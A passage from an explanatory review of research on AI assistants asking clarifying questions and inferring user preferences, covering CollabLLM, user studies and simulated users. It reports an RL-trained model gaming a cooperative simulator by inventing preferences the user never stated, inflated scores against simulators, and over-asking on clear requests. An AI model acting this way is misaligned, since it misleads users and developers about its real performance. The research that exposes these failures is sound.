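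2. For each one, the model continues the conversation for a few turns with GPT-4o-mini, which plays a user with a hidden goal.
3. The system scores the whole conversation. It adds a score for completing the task to a rating of how engaging the conversation was, and subtracts a penalty for length.
4. Training makes the responses with the highest average scores more likely.

The researchers then had 201 online workers write documents with an AI assistant. People who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and finished 10.4% sooner than those who used the original model. They also finished 15.6% sooner than people whose assistant had only been prompted to ask questions. One user of the prompted assistant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

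Training a model to ask more questions can also make it ask unnecessary ones. On a test with both clear and ambiguous questions, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. But it also asked for clarification on 28% of the clear ones, compared with 4% for GPT-4o.

CollabLLM was much less successful at discovering preferences. Bose and colleagues gave it the same tests as CAPE, and it scored 20–26 out of 100, about the same as an untrained model prompted to ask good questions and far below the score from assuming average preferences. CollabLLM varied its questions, choosing a different next question 28–44% of the time when two users had given different answers. But the questions stayed general, such as "What is your background?" and "How do you prefer to learn?". CollabLLM had never trained on preference profiles, so the low scores mainly show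 that general conversational training doesn't teach a model which preferences to ask about.

Later projects have changed the simulated user. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) trains assistants with simulated users who work out what they want during the conversation, which better fits the idea that people construct their preferences as they answer. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains simulated users to respond to and rate each of the assistant's replies.

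### How people respond to questions

Where an assistant puts its questions strongly affects whether people answer them. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies at Google in which 163 people asked chatbots about their own health. In the first, one chatbot asked at least four questions before it gave any answer. All ten participants answered at least some of them, and eight preferred this chatbot to one that answered immediately. In the second, the questions came in the middle or at the end of long answers, and only one participant in ten answered any directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and others took them as things to think about.

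The researchers then moved the answers into a separate column so that the questions stood out. In the last study, 130 people compared this version with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had asked no questions in 90.1% of its first replies. They rated the version with questions more helpful and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference for using either in future. The new layout may have contributed to the better ratings.

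An assistant can often fill a specific gap in a request quickly by asking about it. In *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026), healthcare professionals used an assistant that turns ordinary questions into database searches. It asked for clarification after about a quarter of the questions that users worded themselves. Of 42 clarification exchanges, 40 succeeded, 36 of them in a single round.

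People dislike repeating themselves. Some CollabLLM users complained that it asked for information they had already given. In *RecalibrateGPT* (2026), a survey of 12 heavy chatbot users, participants described retyping the same requirements because the model's answers had drifted away from them.

An assistant's questions can also make people less careful with its answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half of them answered two clarifying questions before the assistant responded. Some responses contained a deliberate error that broke a stated requirement, such as a two-week delivery time for a lock needed within one week.

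| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Responses with an error accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better. They were more likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about (60%) than an error elsewhere (43%). If the travel assistant asks whether a user prefers trains or flights and then suggests a train that arrives after their meeting, the user may be less likely to notice the problem. The assistant's responses to this group also matched their stated preferences, which may explain part of the effect.

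Some products already ask before they go ahead. Zheng and colleagues cite OpenAI's deep research tool and Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Anthropic's study of its programming agent, Claude Code. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it.

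### Learning without asking

An assistant can also learn without asking a question, from the requests and corrections that users make anyway. Suppose the travel assistant shows every new user a fast, expensive train, and 80% of cost-led users and 10% of the others ask for something cheaper. That request raises the probability that the user is cost-led from 50% to 89%. On average, the user's reaction provides 0.40 bits, compared with 0.53 for the best direct question in the earlier example.

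But a lack of complaint is weaker evidence than it seems. Under these assumptions, a user who accepts the train has an 18% chance of being cost-led. If only 40% of cost-led users object, that chance rises to 40%. People in the smart-lock experiment accepted many responses that broke their own requirements, so an assistant that treats acceptance as approval can easily learn the wrong preferences.

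Remembering corrections could spare users some of the effort they complain about. The 12 people in the *RecalibrateGPT* survey gave 96 examples of having to rephrase or correct a request. But even an assistant with a long history of conversations needs to ask questions. Bose and colleagues point out that there is another cold start whenever a new task involves preferences that earlier conversations didn't reveal.

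The main drawback is privacy. To learn this way, a company has to keep a record of what users write or of what it has inferred from it. A direct question shows users what information the assistant is requesting and lets them refuse, but an inference does neither. Correlations between preferences can also reveal things users would not have told the assistant. VISTA, for example, used about eight survey answers to predict people's views on subjects including religion and politics.

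CAPE reduces this risk because its model is small enough to run locally and doesn't need to be retrained on each user's data. Bose and colleagues still recommend that real services obtain consent and remove identifying details.

### How far can simulated users be trusted?

Most experiments on AI questioning use simulated users, partly because, as Montazeralghaem and colleagues note, an untrained system may fail with real ones. But experiments with simulated users can miss failures that a person would notice at once.

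Bose and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to ask about preferences. A language model played the user, cooperating and adding a sentence or two to each answer. The trained model began to refer to things the user had never said. In one conversation, all five questions cited preferences the user had not mentioned, such as a liking for "auditory repetition", and the simulated user accepted them. The questions missed both of the user's real preferences, and four of the five answers contained no useful information.

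In their main tests, Bose and colleagues therefore used the simulator that volunteers nothing. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) goes further and limits the simulated user to a fixed set of preferences. If the assistant asks about anything else, the simulator tells it to use its best judgement. This stops the simulator from inventing answers and makes experiments easier to repeat, but real users misunderstand questions, change their minds and mention things nobody asked about.

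*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people who played customers in 165 customer-service tasks. On an index of similarity to human behaviour and ratings, the best simulator scored 76 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 93 when compared with each other. The simulators were too cooperative, gave too much information at the start and rarely pushed back when the assistant made a mistake, so assistants succeeded more often with them than with people. The gap could be larger for customers with real problems, because the people in the study were also following instructions.

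These differences can make training ineffective. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small language model with different simulators. One simulator was a language model with a prompt to play a user, and another had been fine-tuned on what real people wrote to chatbots. The researchers then asked 283 people to compare the assistants' responses during writing tasks:

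| Comparison | How often people preferred the first assistant |
|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing simulator, against the original model | 51% |
| Trained with the simulator based on real chats, against the original model | 58% |
| Trained with the simulator based on real chats, against the one trained with role-playing | 57% |

Training with the role-playing simulator had raised the assistant's score from 69 to 89 out of 100 when it talked to that same simulator. A developer who tested it only this way would have seen a large improvement that real users didn't notice. Using a larger language model to play the user didn't significantly help. Role-playing simulators can still help, though. CollabLLM also trained with one, and real users preferred the result.
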